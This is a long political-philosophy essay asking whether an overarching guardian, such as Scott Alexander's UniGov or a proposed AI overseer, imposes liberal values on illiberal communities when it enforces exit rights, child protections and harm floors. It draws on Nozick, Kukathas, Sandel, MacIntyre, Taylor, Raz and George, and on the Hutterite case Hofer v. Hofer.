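# Do exit rights and harm floors impose liberal values on illiberal communities?

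## What does a minimal guardian guarantee, and what is the charge against it?

One way for people with conflicting values to live in peace under one order is to live in separate communities. Each community sets its own rules, however strict, while an authority above them guarantees that anyone may leave, children have some protection, and nobody suffers harm beyond a set limit. The blogger Scott Alexander told a story about such an authority in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014).

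In the story, a wizard gives the world a map to an unsettled archipelago and a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives start towns that ban sexual deviance, social justice activists start towns that ban slurs, and followers of Ayn Rand start towns that don't regulate business. Some people who badly want to lose weight start towns that ban leaving an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most colonies have a charter, admit only people who agree with it, and choose their own form of government, which can be an absolute monarchy. The wizard then joins the colonies in a united government, UniGov, whose army stops any colony that tries to invade another.

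Alexander designed this scheme to solve a problem about harm. A government that punishes only violence and theft can't address the damage that a shared culture can do, for instance through tobacco advertising. If it also punishes indirect damage, every faction will call whatever it dislikes a harm, and people will go back to fighting for control over one another. Separate colonies let each faction have the culture it wants without forcing it on the rest.

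In a colony that Alexander names Christiantopia, the conservative Christians raise a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Unlike her parents, she never agreed to the charter. Under UniGov's rules, she may walk into its embassy whenever she wants to leave, ask for a free ticket, and fly the next day to a colony that suits her. If anyone in Christiantopia blocks her way to the embassy, threatens her family or otherwise pressures her to stay, UniGov burns the city.

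UniGov is an example of a *guardian*, an authority, human or artificial, that enforces a few guarantees across communities and otherwise leaves those communities alone. Christiantopia is an *illiberal community*, a group whose rules restrict its members' choices, equality or dissent in ways a liberal state could not. A chess club that expels cheats is strict but not illiberal. The daughter's case shows why a guardian might need three guarantees rather than one.

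Most obviously, she needs an *exit right*, which is a person's enforceable right to leave a community. A *formal* exit right forbids anyone to stop the person leaving, and a *substantive* one also secures the means to leave. If UniGov only punished people who blocked the embassy door, the daughter's right would be formal. The free ticket makes it partly substantive, but she may still have no money, no trade and nobody to meet her when she arrives.

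A child also needs some protection before she is old enough to use an embassy. Alexander calls free movement "not nearly enough" for children, because a child may not know that she can leave, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore imposes strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other colonies.

Suppose, finally, that the town flogs her for blasphemy the day before she would have gone to the embassy. A right to leave comes too late to prevent that. A *harm floor*, a list of things no community may do to anyone, whatever its values, would have helped. A floor that forbids flogging covers her whether she leaves or stays, even if her neighbours think she deserves it. Alexander's UniGov punishes attacks between colonies and coercion that keeps people in, but he doesn't list what a colony may not do to an adult who has not asked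 to leave, and he jokes about one that throws flag-burners to the wolves. An explicit floor appears only in a later proposal, written for AI.

### From Nozick to artificial guardians

Alexander credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a similar idea. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people against force and theft, enforces contracts and does little else. He conceded that such a state may look "pale and unexciting", but argued that its structure is what is worth saving from the tradition of utopian writing. Nobody knows which kind of society suits people best, he reasoned, and it would be surprising if a single kind suited everyone. He therefore preferred letting people try different communities to designing one society for everyone. People would found, join and leave communities, and a community that served its members badly would lose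 them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick describes the framework around this process. The framework protects people's liberty to enter and leave communities and keeps the peace among them, although Nozick also allows that it might have no "central authority". The entry adds that he must be presuming ordinary rights of person, property and contract, except where people give those rights up on joining a community. Because of this exception, a community in Nozick's framework can be about as illiberal as its members agree to make it, even though their children never agreed.

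Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, used the image of the archipelago eleven years before Alexander did. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argues that a free society is a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, not a hierarchy of authorities. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of the book, explains that the islands are associations and the sea is the liberal society. Each association makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and people who will not comply leave or are excluded. This picture leaves little room for a guardian. *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), in the Mises Review, quotes Kukathas on his own evident sympathy with some forms of anarchism, but notes that he leaves the state some legitimate role.

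The philosophical literature on association treats exit as one right among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses it alongside the right to exclude and the right of organisations to govern themselves. Kukathas gives groups broad rights of both these kinds and relies on exit to protect the individual. Under that arrangement, someone has to ensure that people can leave, and this is UniGov's role.

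Speculation about advanced AI supplied a candidate for the job. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in a book that year. Two of them come close to the idea of a minimal guardian. In one, a "Benevolent Dictator" runs society and enforces strict rules that most people welcome, which is far more than a guardian would do. In the other, a "Gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building a second superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but it guarantees nothing to a person in the daughter's position.

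*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) comes closer. Roko, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposes a separate utopia for every individual, with an AI advocate to act on that person's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer. People may pool their resources and live together. Baseline rules bind everyone, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using one's utopia as a weapon, and other AIs check that nobody commits aggression. This guardian has an explicit harm floor, though one commenter on the forum disputes at length whether any such rules would hold. Roko argues that people mostly fight with those who live near them, and so expects separation to provide most of the protection. Exit comes up only late in the discussion, when Roko considers a person who was created by somebody else's advocate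 and consents to mistreatment. Roko then turns to Alexander's rule that everyone must learn about the alternatives and have the option to leave.

Other writers on the future after advanced AI cite Nozick and Alexander but don't propose a guardian to enforce exit rights or a harm floor. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill coins the word *viatopia* for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, whatever that proves to be. He also defines it numerically, as a state with an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The essay provisionally lists conditions that might put a society in this position, such as material abundance, very low catastrophic risk,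 open options, and deliberation in which the better arguments win over time. A note cites schemes by Nozick and Alexander that could be read as versions of viatopia, along with MacAskill's own earlier idea of a "morally exploratory world" in which people's free choices let the best societies win out.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, writes that Nozick's scheme has arguably become the nearest thing to a consensus about what a good society after advanced AI would look like. But Ramsahoye finds this consensus in the writing of the AI alignment, effective altruist, rationalist and progress-studies communities. These communities overlap heavily and lean liberal or libertarian, so their agreement is poor evidence of what a devout Christiantopian would agree to.

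Ramsahoye adds the question of how such a world could last. One culture may take over the rest if communities struggle to keep their cultures going and people and ideas cross borders easily, while strong cultures with closed borders trap people where they were born. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the article, observes that the filters and closed borders that protect a community from takeover also lock its members in. Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation that protects entry and exit by law, a way for dissatisfied groups to found new communities, and perhaps a parliament of AI representatives, one for each culture, which the article presents as a variation on UniGov. Cooperation is voluntary by default, but a community is immune from interference only while it upholds "minimum liberal standards", above all freedom of exit and entry. One that locks its members in may face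 targeted, non-violent intervention to dismantle it.

### Two kinds of neutrality

Alexander hopes for neutrality, writing that liberalism works only when all sides can see a neutral principle that everyone must follow, and that this principle cannot be the Bible or *Atlas Shrugged*. A rule has *neutrality of justification* when the case for it does not assume that one way of life is better than another, and *neutrality of effect* when it makes no way of life harder to sustain than another. A ban on loud noise after ten at night is neutral in justification, because people need sleep whatever they believe, but it is not neutral in effect, because it makes worship much harder for a sect that must drum at midnight.

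Nozick argued that a rule can affect people unequally and still be neutral. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* imagines a society where some men are potential rapists of women and no woman is a potential rapist. A ban on rape there would benefit some people at the expense of others, but it would be absurd for the potential rapists to call it sexist, because it has an independent justification: people are entitled to control their own bodies, choose their sexual partners, and live safe from violence and threats of it. For the rule to count as neutral, lawmakers must also have adopted or kept it for something like the reasons that justify it. Nozick leaves open how to judge a justified rule that survives only because of whom it benefits.

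This answers a complaint about effects. A guardian needs some such argument, because no set of rules could affect every colony equally. An exit right burdens a strict religious colony more than a colony of stamp collectors, but a guardian that let every colony stop its members from leaving would favour the strict one instead. The argument is much weaker against a critic who asks how the rules are justified, because Nozick's independent reason is itself a claim about what persons are owed. That claim includes the right to choose one's sexual partners, which a community that arranges its children's marriages denies. The ban on rape can survive this objection, since many moral traditions condemn rape on grounds of their own. The daughter's ticket is harder to defend, because Christiantopia and UniGov may disagree about whether she ought to be free to go.

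### The charge

The case against the guardian is that its guarantees need more than they appear to, namely a liberal view of the person. On this argument, whoever enforces them rules the communities in general, and it is misleading to speak of only a few guarantees.

The claim about hidden needs has good support. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience, but object that a right to leave is insufficient if it means only that nobody may coerce the leaver. People must also have the capabilities to go. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) makes a similar point with the example of a private association of whites that ostracises a family and any white who refuses to join in. Each member is only exercising freedom of association, yet the result may be a stable order resembling apartheid, which some people cannot in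 practice leave. A guardian that checks only whether people are forcibly kept from leaving would find nothing wrong. The other guarantees expand in a similar way. Protecting children requires someone to define an adequate upbringing, and writing a harm floor requires someone to decide whether shunning, or a childhood spent in terror of hell, counts as harm.

Even if a guardian accepts all that and equips people to leave, a critic can ask why leaving should matter so much. A natural answer appeals to *autonomy*, shaping one's own life by choosing, with reflection, among real alternatives. A daughter who looks into five colonies and decides to stay in Christiantopia is as autonomous as one who leaves. But autonomy is one ideal among several, and communitarians and perfectionists resist making it the foundation. *Communitarians* hold that persons are partly formed by communities they did not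 choose, and that political theory must start from this. They may say that the girl at the embassy is a daughter and a member of a congregation before she is a chooser, and that UniGov treats these ties as separate from who she is. *Perfectionists* hold that a state may promote good ways of life and discourage bad ones, as when a government bans gambling because it thinks gambling wastes a life. They may ask why Christiantopia should not keep its young people from what it sincerely regards as ruin, when UniGov acts on an ideal of its own.

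Some supporters of these schemes would accept this part of the charge. Alexander says that the archipelago applies liberalism one level up, to communities instead of individuals, and that it answers liberalism's problems with "much more liberalism". Ramsahoye justifies intervention by appealing to the "higher-order value of individual freedom and human agency". *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, warns that a large AI system built on any single moral doctrine would reproduce cultural hegemony, but also asks for values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least do not preclude them. It acknowledges that where values fundamentally conflict, designing AI involves choosing between them.

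A guardian's defender has two ways to avoid that plea. One depends on a distinction within liberalism. *Comprehensive liberalism* defends liberal arrangements as part of a view of how to live, usually one centred on personal autonomy. *Political liberalism* defends them only as fair terms of cooperation among people who disagree about how to live. A comprehensive liberal gives the daughter her ticket because a life she has chosen is better than one she merely inherited. A political liberal gives it to her because atheists and Christians have to share the archipelago, and neither could reasonably accept a rule that let the other hold people captive. Only the comprehensive liberal ranks ways of life, but the political liberal may assume the same picture of the person less openly, by treating the daughter as a separate party to the terms rather than as part of her family.

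Kukathas bases the exit right on conscience instead. He argues that freedom of association has value even for people who take no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their conscience and beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs freely. This justification does not require valuing autonomy, but it seems to support only the thin, formal right that Baccarini and Perhat find inadequate. The charge of hidden liberalism is therefore weakest against a guardian that only forbids communities from stopping people who want to leave, and it gets stronger as the guardian does more to help them.

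The charge's conclusion concerns *general rule*, which is authority that has no fixed limit of subject and whose holder has the last word on its limits. An absolute monarch who may legislate on anything and whose judges never overrule him has general rule, while a river commission that sets speed limits for barges and answers to a court does not. Whether an authority rules generally therefore depends on the scope of its power and who can check it, not on the reasons behind its rules. An inter-island body whose only power is to stop people working on Sundays, and which answers to an independent court, enforces an openly partisan rule but comes nowhere near general rule. A monarch who refuses to favour any way of life but reserves the right to decide every question does rule generally, though his reasons are neutral. So even if a critic proved that the guarantees rest on a liberal view of the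 person, that would not show how much the guardian governs.

A further argument, based on enforcement, might close the gap. Almost anything a community does can make leaving harder, including which language its schools use, who owns the land, how early people marry, and whether a family may speak to a daughter who has left. A guardian ordered to ensure that people can really leave has a reason to look into all of these. Someone must also decide which of them count as obstacles, and if the guardian decides without appeal, it has begun to set the limits of its own power.

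None of this depends on the guarantee being liberal. A theocratic guardian charged with ensuring that everyone everywhere has the opportunity to pray daily would have just as much reason to inspect working hours, roads and family quarrels. And a guardian with liberal reasons might stay within a short list if another body wrote the list and could enforce it against the guardian. If the critic proves that UniGov's reasons are liberal, Christiantopia can complain that UniGov owes it a justification it could accept and has not yet given one. To show that UniGov also rules Christiantopia in effect, the critic would have to examine what UniGov's officers do there and who has the authority to stop them.

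## What do communitarian and perfectionist critics say against neutrality?

The philosophers who developed the charge of hidden liberalism were writing about the United States and Canada, not an archipelago. Their main target was John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks readers to imagine people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own religion, talents or aims. Any of them might turn out to be a monk or a gambler, so Rawls expects them to choose rules that leave each person free to pursue their own aims. People choosing in the same way for a world of colonies might well arrive at rules like UniGov's.

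### Membership as choice and as duty

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, replied in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1998; first edition 1982) that Rawls's argument works only for people who regard themselves as never identified by their aims and always able to stand back from them, assess them and perhaps revise them. He calls such a person the unencumbered self. The matching idea of freedom, he wrote in *The Politics of Public Identity* (2000), is that people are free when they can choose their own ends and are bound only by attachments and duties they have chosen. *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* helped start the communitarian movement, though Commonweal's *Public Philosophy* notes that Sandel later tried to distance himself from it.

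Sandel doubts that anyone with much character lives like this. He thinks some loyalties are part of who a person is, and that she discovers them by reflection. A farmer in Christiantopia, for example, might find it odd if a visitor asked when he had chosen his faith, because he may never have thought of it as a choice.

Sandel argues that American judges have treated religious duties as preferences. In a 1985 case about prayer in Alabama's schools, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a faith deserves respect when it comes from the believer's own "free and voluntary choice". Sandel's lecture *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (1997) treats this sentence as a clear statement of freedom as choice, and Mars Hill Audio's *God is more than a choice* quotes his objection that it confuses pursuing a preference with exercising a duty. Sandel also discusses another 1985 case, in which the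 Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that let employees refuse to work on their Sabbath. The Court observed that other workers might also have good reasons for wanting a weekend day off. But wanting a day off is different from believing that God commands you to rest that day.

The same complaint can be made against UniGov's embassy. It gives a ticket to anyone who asks, as if membership of Christiantopia were optional, but the farmer considers his membership a duty.

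Rawls answered this kind of objection in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by narrowing his claim to people's legal status as citizens. In private, a citizen may find it unthinkable to stand apart from her religion, but she keeps her legal standing if her faith changes. Rawls's example is Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus and remained, for public purposes, the same man. A formal exit right requires little more than this. The farmer may still believe that membership is a duty to God and that anyone who leaves commits a grave sin. The right removes only the power to enforce that duty by confining people. Similarly, a Catholic can believe that marriage is indissoluble while living in a country that grants divorces.

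One drawback of this answer is that UniGov would have to overrule communities that make faith a condition of legal standing, where an apostate loses property or civil status. Another is that a colony could not offer its members an irrevocable vow, though some people may want to make one because it is irrevocable.

Sandel's own alternative might serve the farmer worse. He prefers an older republican idea that freedom means sharing in self-government, so the state must help form its citizens' character. In his lecture, he traces the decline of this idea through two Supreme Court rulings. In 1940 the Court upheld a flag salute in public schools after one school had expelled two children of Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing it. Justice Felix Frankfurter defended the salute as a way to build the common feeling that liberty depends on. Three years later the Court reversed itself, and Justice Robert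 Jackson wrote that no official can prescribe what is orthodox in matters of opinion. For Sandel, the second ruling marked the arrival of the new, neutral idea of freedom. But that ruling also protected people acting from a religious duty they did not regard as optional. A UniGov that set out to form character across the islands would be far more dangerous to Christiantopia than one that gives out tickets. In *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* (1999), Richard Dagger makes the related complaint that Sandel's attack threatens liberal principles he implicitly relies on.

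Sandel is more persuasive about candour. In *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (2026), an interview with Nathan Gardels, he argues that toleration which avoids moral judgement ends in bad faith, because it decides public questions in ways that seem to favour some people's convictions. His example is *Roe v. Wade*, in which the Supreme Court professed neutrality about the moral status of the fetus and then laid down trimester rules that seemed to imply an answer. UniGov would show much the same bad faith if it claimed to have no view on whether the daughter belongs to herself or to her congregation, and then burned the city that treated her as belonging to her congregation.

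Sandel thinks people should debate such questions. He says Americans did so over same-sex marriage, and many changed their minds as they came to know gay friends, neighbours and children. The archipelago gives people less occasion for such debate and contact, because the daughter can leave and her parents never have to meet her new neighbours.

### Liberalism as one tradition among others

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher, thinks there is no neutral ground to argue from. Bernard Williams, reviewing MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) in the London Review of Books, reports its thesis that every idea of justice, and even of practical reasoning, is relative to some tradition. On this view, liberalism is also a tradition, although it began as an attempt to do without one. Leadership University's *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that liberalism's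 opponents have trouble being heard because people in a liberal culture treat their conflict with liberalism as a conflict within it. For example, when Christiantopia's elders tell UniGov's ambassador that the girl belongs to God, he writes down that her parents would prefer her to stay.

In his 1984 lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre argued that liberal morality requires people to abstract themselves "from all social particularity and partiality" when they judge (quoted in Catholic World Report's *The man who has no country has no God, either*). He thinks this does damage because people learn their morality as members of a particular family or country, and may lose their grip on it if they cut themselves off from that group. He concedes that patriots are a standing moral danger because they exempt something from criticism, but replies that liberals are also a danger because they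 leave every tie open to being argued away.

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) holds that people start from roles they inherit but need not accept the moral limits of the communities that gave them those roles. It therefore doesn't follow from his view that Christiantopia may keep the daughter. In a later essay on toleration, he argued that the modern state is not neutral and never could be, and that for this reason nobody should trust it to promote any set of values, including liberty and autonomy. So although he is one of the harshest critics of neutrality, he wants the state not to interfere.

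The argument also doesn't show that people in other traditions can't accept an idea that began in one tradition. Double-entry bookkeeping came out of the merchant cities of Italy, and shopkeepers everywhere use it without adopting the culture of those cities. MacIntyre could answer that a right to leave one's congregation is unlike bookkeeping because it settles whose claims come first. But he would then need to show that other traditions have no grounds of their own for such a right. That depends on what those traditions teach, so a general theory of tradition can't establish it.

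The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor takes his main case from Quebec. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he starts from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a liberal society unites around fair treatment and adopts no view about the ends of life. Taylor traces this to Kant and to the belief that human dignity consists largely in autonomy. On that belief, a government that officially favours one view of the ends of life fails to respect people who hold another. Quebec's governments favoured one by treating the survival of French culture as a good. The province generally barred French speakers and immigrants, but not English-speaking Canadians, from sending their children to English-language schools. Taylor insists that such policies aim to ensure that there will be people who want to use French, as well as keeping it available to those who might.

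Taylor defends a kind of liberal society that can pursue such a goal, provided it respects dissenters and protects fundamental rights, including life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. The right to choose the language of one's shop sign is not among them, so a government may restrict it for a strong enough reason. A guardian works in a similar way, with a short list of protections that nobody may override and wide discretion over everything else. Taylor's disagreement with Dworkin is also more relevant to schooling than to exit, since Quebec told many parents which schools they could use but did not stop them from moving to Ontario.

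Taylor then gives up the claim that liberalism is neutral. He writes that it is "a fighting creed", which expresses the outlook of one range of cultures and grew out of Christianity. Mainstream Islam, on his account, does not separate politics from religion as liberals expect. He has in mind the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, in which some Muslims called for the author's death. Liberals have to draw a line in such cases, because a society either forbids murder or allows it. Taylor admits that "this is how we do things here" is awkward to say to fellow citizens whose culture does them differently. It would be even more awkward coming from UniGov, which is outside Christiantopia and so cannot appeal to how things are done "here".

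Bhikhu Parekh, a British political theorist, objects to equating liberalism with the good, because it keeps people from asking whether liberal principles are good and whether some nonliberal ones might be too. He was replying in Boston Review to the feminist philosopher Susan Okin, who seemed to want to deny group rights to deeply sexist cultures. Parekh argues that it is no use telling members of a minority that they live in a liberal society, because they are part of that society and are not liberal, and he thinks liberals owe them a better answer.

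Parekh calls forced marriage and clitoridectomy evil on any conceivable moral ground. In other cases, he thinks outsiders judge badly. He cites Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated, while many French feminists saw only subordination. He would demand respect for certain basic rights and "go no further". He warns that a community under constant attack unites in its own defense, whereas ordinary contact with the wider society generally produces pressure for reform. Christiantopia has an island to itself and much less of that contact, so reform could take a long time there under his approach.

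### What liberals mean by neutral

Rawls and Charles Larmore, a fellow American political liberal, never promised that liberal rules would affect all ways of life equally. Rawls abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable because whatever a state does will influence which doctrines gain followers. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes the further difficulty of choosing a baseline. To say that a law favours Christianity, one must know how Christianity would have fared under a neutral law. If the neutral result is equal numbers for every faith, a country that is 60 per cent Christian and 2 per cent Hindu ought to equalise them. If it is the present distribution, the test protects the results of past favouritism. The exit right raises the same problem, since there is no obvious reason to treat a world in which members cannot leave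 their communities as the neutral baseline.

Most liberals therefore defend neutrality of justification. Tahzib, who sides with the perfectionists, thinks this is too weak, and borrows an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. The state of Convivia makes Buddhism its official religion solely because this will promote peace and public spirit. Few people would call that policy neutral, even though the reasons for it are. Kramer tries to show that such policies aren't neutral by looking at the state's aims. He argues that a state that requires school prayers to keep the peace also intends to favour religion, because it has chosen that as its means. Tahzib replies that people do not intend every effect of what they do. If the prayers put a whole generation off religion, the legislators would still have done everything they intended. He concludes that neutrality has several dimensions, and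 that a policy can be neutral in its justification or intention but not in its effects. By that measure, the exit right is not neutral in its effects, and the argument has to be about the reasons for it.

Larmore argues, in a passage that Butcher (2023) quotes in *Justice and the Good*, that respect for people requires principles that they too could see as justified. People can think and act on reasons, so anyone who secures their obedience by threats alone treats them as mere objects of coercion. Rawls similarly requires that the reasons for denying people a liberty be ones that they might reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He remarks that Servetus, the sixteenth-century heretic, could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but a reason must be more than understandable to pass this test. The daughter could likewise tell the elders who bar her way that it is not enough for her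 to understand their reasons.

But the elders could raise the same objection to UniGov, which threatens to burn their city for a reason they reject. Larmore's principle settles the dispute only if their objection counts for less than hers, presumably because they refuse her the respect they demand for themselves. Larmore accepts that he is relying on a moral premise. He has argued that liberals must start from respect for persons and cannot derive it from agreement. Many Christians share this commitment, which assumes less than the belief that a self-chosen life is best, but a community that puts the family's claims above the individual's may not.

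Some arguments for public justification lose force outside a democracy. The philosopher Colin Bird, whom Butcher discusses, holds that citizens owe one another acceptable reasons because they jointly write their laws, and Rawls connects his test with civic friendship. The islanders did not write UniGov's rules, and they sailed to separate islands because they did not want to share a political life. Rawls himself set different, less demanding terms for dealing with "decent" peoples who are not liberal.

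Butcher's argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to enlarge the exit right while staying neutral. He contends that nobody can decide which liberties deserve constitutional protection without asking what liberty is good for. Similarly, it is hard to say how much help UniGov owes the daughter without some idea of what the right to leave is for. If the right is meant only to prevent captivity, it is enough that nobody stops her from leaving, but she may need much more if it is meant to make a decent life possible elsewhere.

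William Galston, an American political theorist, wants a basis for liberalism that requires less of believers. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), he contrasts a liberalism of autonomy with a liberalism of diversity. The first comes from the Enlightenment and values self-examination, while the second goes back to the Reformation and the need for people of different faiths to live together. He argues that a state that promotes autonomy puts pressure on every group that lives by faith or custom, and so reduces the diversity that liberals say they value. Galston's liberalism would protect Christiantopia as it is, without requiring it to turn its members into sceptics.

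Galston still wants a right to leave that meets demanding conditions, but the value of diversity alone can't justify it. Sealed colonies might well stay more varied than colonies whose members come and go, which gradually grow alike. He also needs the premise that a community may not keep a person who no longer shares its way of life. That premise is about what individuals are owed, and the elders might contest it as readily as they contest autonomy.

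### Does the embassy assume that leaving can be good?

When UniGov protects someone who leaves, it may be assuming that leaving can be good for her, or only that it is wrong to hold someone by force. The second assumption seems to be enough for a formal right to leave. A man may believe that his sister is wrong to leave a decent husband, and that leaving will do her no good, and still believe that the husband does worse if he locks her in.

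Few people, however, think it is always wrong to hold someone to a duty by force. States jail deserters, including conscripts who never agreed to serve, and make absent fathers pay for their children. The elders can say that the daughter is deserting too. To answer them, UniGov must claim that nobody may enforce a congregation's duties with a locked gate, even if a state may enforce a soldier's. There are decent reasons for this distinction, since an army protects people from attack and forced faith may not be faith at all. But in drawing it, UniGov takes a position on what religious duties are. That position is much weaker than the claim that chosen lives are better than inherited ones, and critics who infer that claim directly from the right to leave need a further argument.

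UniGov's free ticket is harder to defend on such minimal grounds. One can call it compensation, since Christiantopia raised the daughter to depend on the colony, and the ticket keeps poverty from holding her there as the gate would. That defence might also justify a few weeks' lodging. It does not justify having a teacher tell every child about the other colonies, whether or not anyone is holding the child back. A child who learns about five other ways to live also learns that people compare them, and her parents may have hoped she would never think of their religion as something to compare.

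### Perfectionists who agree about neutrality and little else

Perfectionists do not object to basing the exit right on a view of the good life. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, would accept the charge against UniGov. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, who needs the mental capacity to plan, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and when to scratch himself, and little else. Nobody coerces him, but all his choices are trivial. The example shows why an unlocked gate might not be enough for the daughter. Raz adds that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good. A government should therefore encourage good options and may discourage worthless ones, mostly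 without coercion.

Part of Raz's case depends on the kind of society people live in. He holds that nobody can prosper without autonomy in a society where people change jobs, move house and choose their own spouses. Perhaps people can prosper without it on a fishing island where children inherit their parents' trade and marry whom their parents pick. Raz thinks communities like this harm their children by failing to prepare them for autonomy, and that outsiders may be justified in gradually drawing such communities into the wider society. But he also warns that tearing people out of their community could leave them with no rewarding life. He often recommends toleration, as long as the community can offer its members, including the young, acceptable prospects. A guardian that followed Raz would have a strong reason to help people leaving for a mobile modern society, and a reason to be slow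 to change the island they left.

His argument also sets no obvious limit on a guardian's powers. If people need good options, then the islands' schools, trades and arts all matter, and a few guarantees will look like a poor way to provide those options. Tahzib goes further and argues that states have a duty to promote the good life, not merely permission to do so. A view of the good does lead towards wide powers when it comes with such a duty, because a guardian that confined itself to exit, children and harm would fail in that duty.

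Robert George, a Catholic legal philosopher at Princeton, agrees with Raz that the state cannot be neutral but rejects Raz's ideal of autonomy. In *Making Men Moral* (1993), he argues that autonomy is not good in itself, and that freedom matters because people can become good only by choosing well. He concludes that laws can't force anyone to be virtuous, but they can keep bad examples from spreading and preserve a moral environment that makes good choices easier. Christiantopia's elders might cite this book to defend their ban on sexual deviance.

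It would be harder to cite George in defence of a community that stops its members from leaving. In *What Is Religious Freedom?*, he argues that faith "cannot be faith" unless it is free, so anyone who cares about a person's good must respect her liberty to seek religious truth. Moschella, in *Beyond Equal Liberty*, likewise defends religious liberty because religion is an objective good, which deserves more legal protection than mere preferences do. Neither argument rests on the value of choice for its own sake, so a believer who distrusts autonomy can accept both.

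However, they do not quite protect exit, because a town could excuse the daughter from prayers and still forbid her to live with a woman or to move away. And if the right to leave rested on the good of religion, a man who left to join another church would have a stronger claim than one who left for a better job, whereas UniGov gives both the same right to leave.

### What each critic would have to prove

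To argue against a formal exit right, Sandel would have to show that force is part of the bond between members and their community, or that the mere existence of a way out weakens that bond for those who stay. Showing that members feel bound is not enough. The claim that a way out weakens the bond is empirical, and may be true of some communities. MacIntyre would need to find traditions that approve of captivity on reflection, and show that nothing in them counts against it. Taylor has put liberty among the rights that no culture may override, which places him on the side of a formal exit right. George would have to explain how a town can keep an unbeliever by force for the sake of a good that she can have only if she is free.

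The critics' objection is stronger when applied to children. An adult can have a right to leave without ever thinking about it, but UniGov's lessons will change a child who sits through them. If unchosen ties form a person in the way Sandel describes, a teacher who presents home as one colony among many is helping to form a different person. Sandel would still have to explain why parents have a better claim to form the child. Taylor could appeal to cultural survival, but Quebec's language laws only partly support him, because a child in a French school in Montreal can still learn about the rest of the world. Raz would have the opposite difficulty of explaining why a guardian that values autonomy should settle for one visiting teacher.

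The case against the harm floor depends almost entirely on which practices the floor bans. None of these critics defends flogging a girl for blasphemy, and Parekh thinks the worst practices are evil on any moral view. A critic who wants to prove that the floor is liberal must therefore pick a particular ban, such as one on shunning or unequal inheritance, and show that only someone who already values autonomy or equality would call the practice a harm. Raz, who counts a serious loss of autonomy as harm, might well keep both bans. Parekh would first want to know how the people who live under these customs see them.

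## What must a guardian do to make a right to leave real?

UniGov's embassy offers the daughter of Christiantopia an open door and a free ticket. Philosophers who write about real religious and ethnic communities disagree about whether this is too much or far too little. One can rank their demands from weakest to strongest: no force against a person who leaves, no reprisals, some money or property to leave with, knowledge of the alternatives, the ability to judge them, and somewhere that will take the leaver in.

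People can have what the upper steps provide and still lack something a lower step provides, as happened in Manitoba. The Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who farm in colonies and own everything in common. When some members of the Interlake Colony joined another denomination, the Radio Church of God, the colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of its assets. Esau reports in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) and refused them any share. They knew of another faith, had judged it better, and could settle anywhere in the country. Nobody was holding them, but they had worked for the colony without wages and now owned nothing.

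### An open gate

To protect the right to leave, a guardian needs an office that people can reach and officers who will enter the community to free someone whose relatives have locked her in. Kukathas, who bases the right on conscience, would have the guardian do little more. He would let a strict community stay strict as long as members who object in conscience may leave. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes him calling this the individual's "only fundamental right". On this view, members' only other rights are those that follow from it or that the community chooses to grant.

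His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted her role and doesn't want to live anywhere else. Baccarini and Perhat report that he counts her as free even if she has never heard that she could leave. He does not think freedom requires reflection, since people take up many of the activities they cherish on a whim or by accident. So the village has no duty to teach its members how to choose.

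Kukathas also thinks that people can be free to leave even if they must give up a lot to do so. An employer who raises a worker's pay gives her more to lose by resigning, but she has no complaint. This is a good answer to anyone who wants leaving to involve no loss. The political theorist Jacob Levy, whom Ben-Porath (2010) cites in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, goes further and says that a culture people can leave without losing anything is not a culture at all. But the pay rise keeps the worker by improving her job, while a community that stops its daughters from learning a trade keeps them by making their alternatives worse. Baccarini and Perhat object to barriers of this second kind, which come from deliberate policy and leave a person with only miserable places to go.

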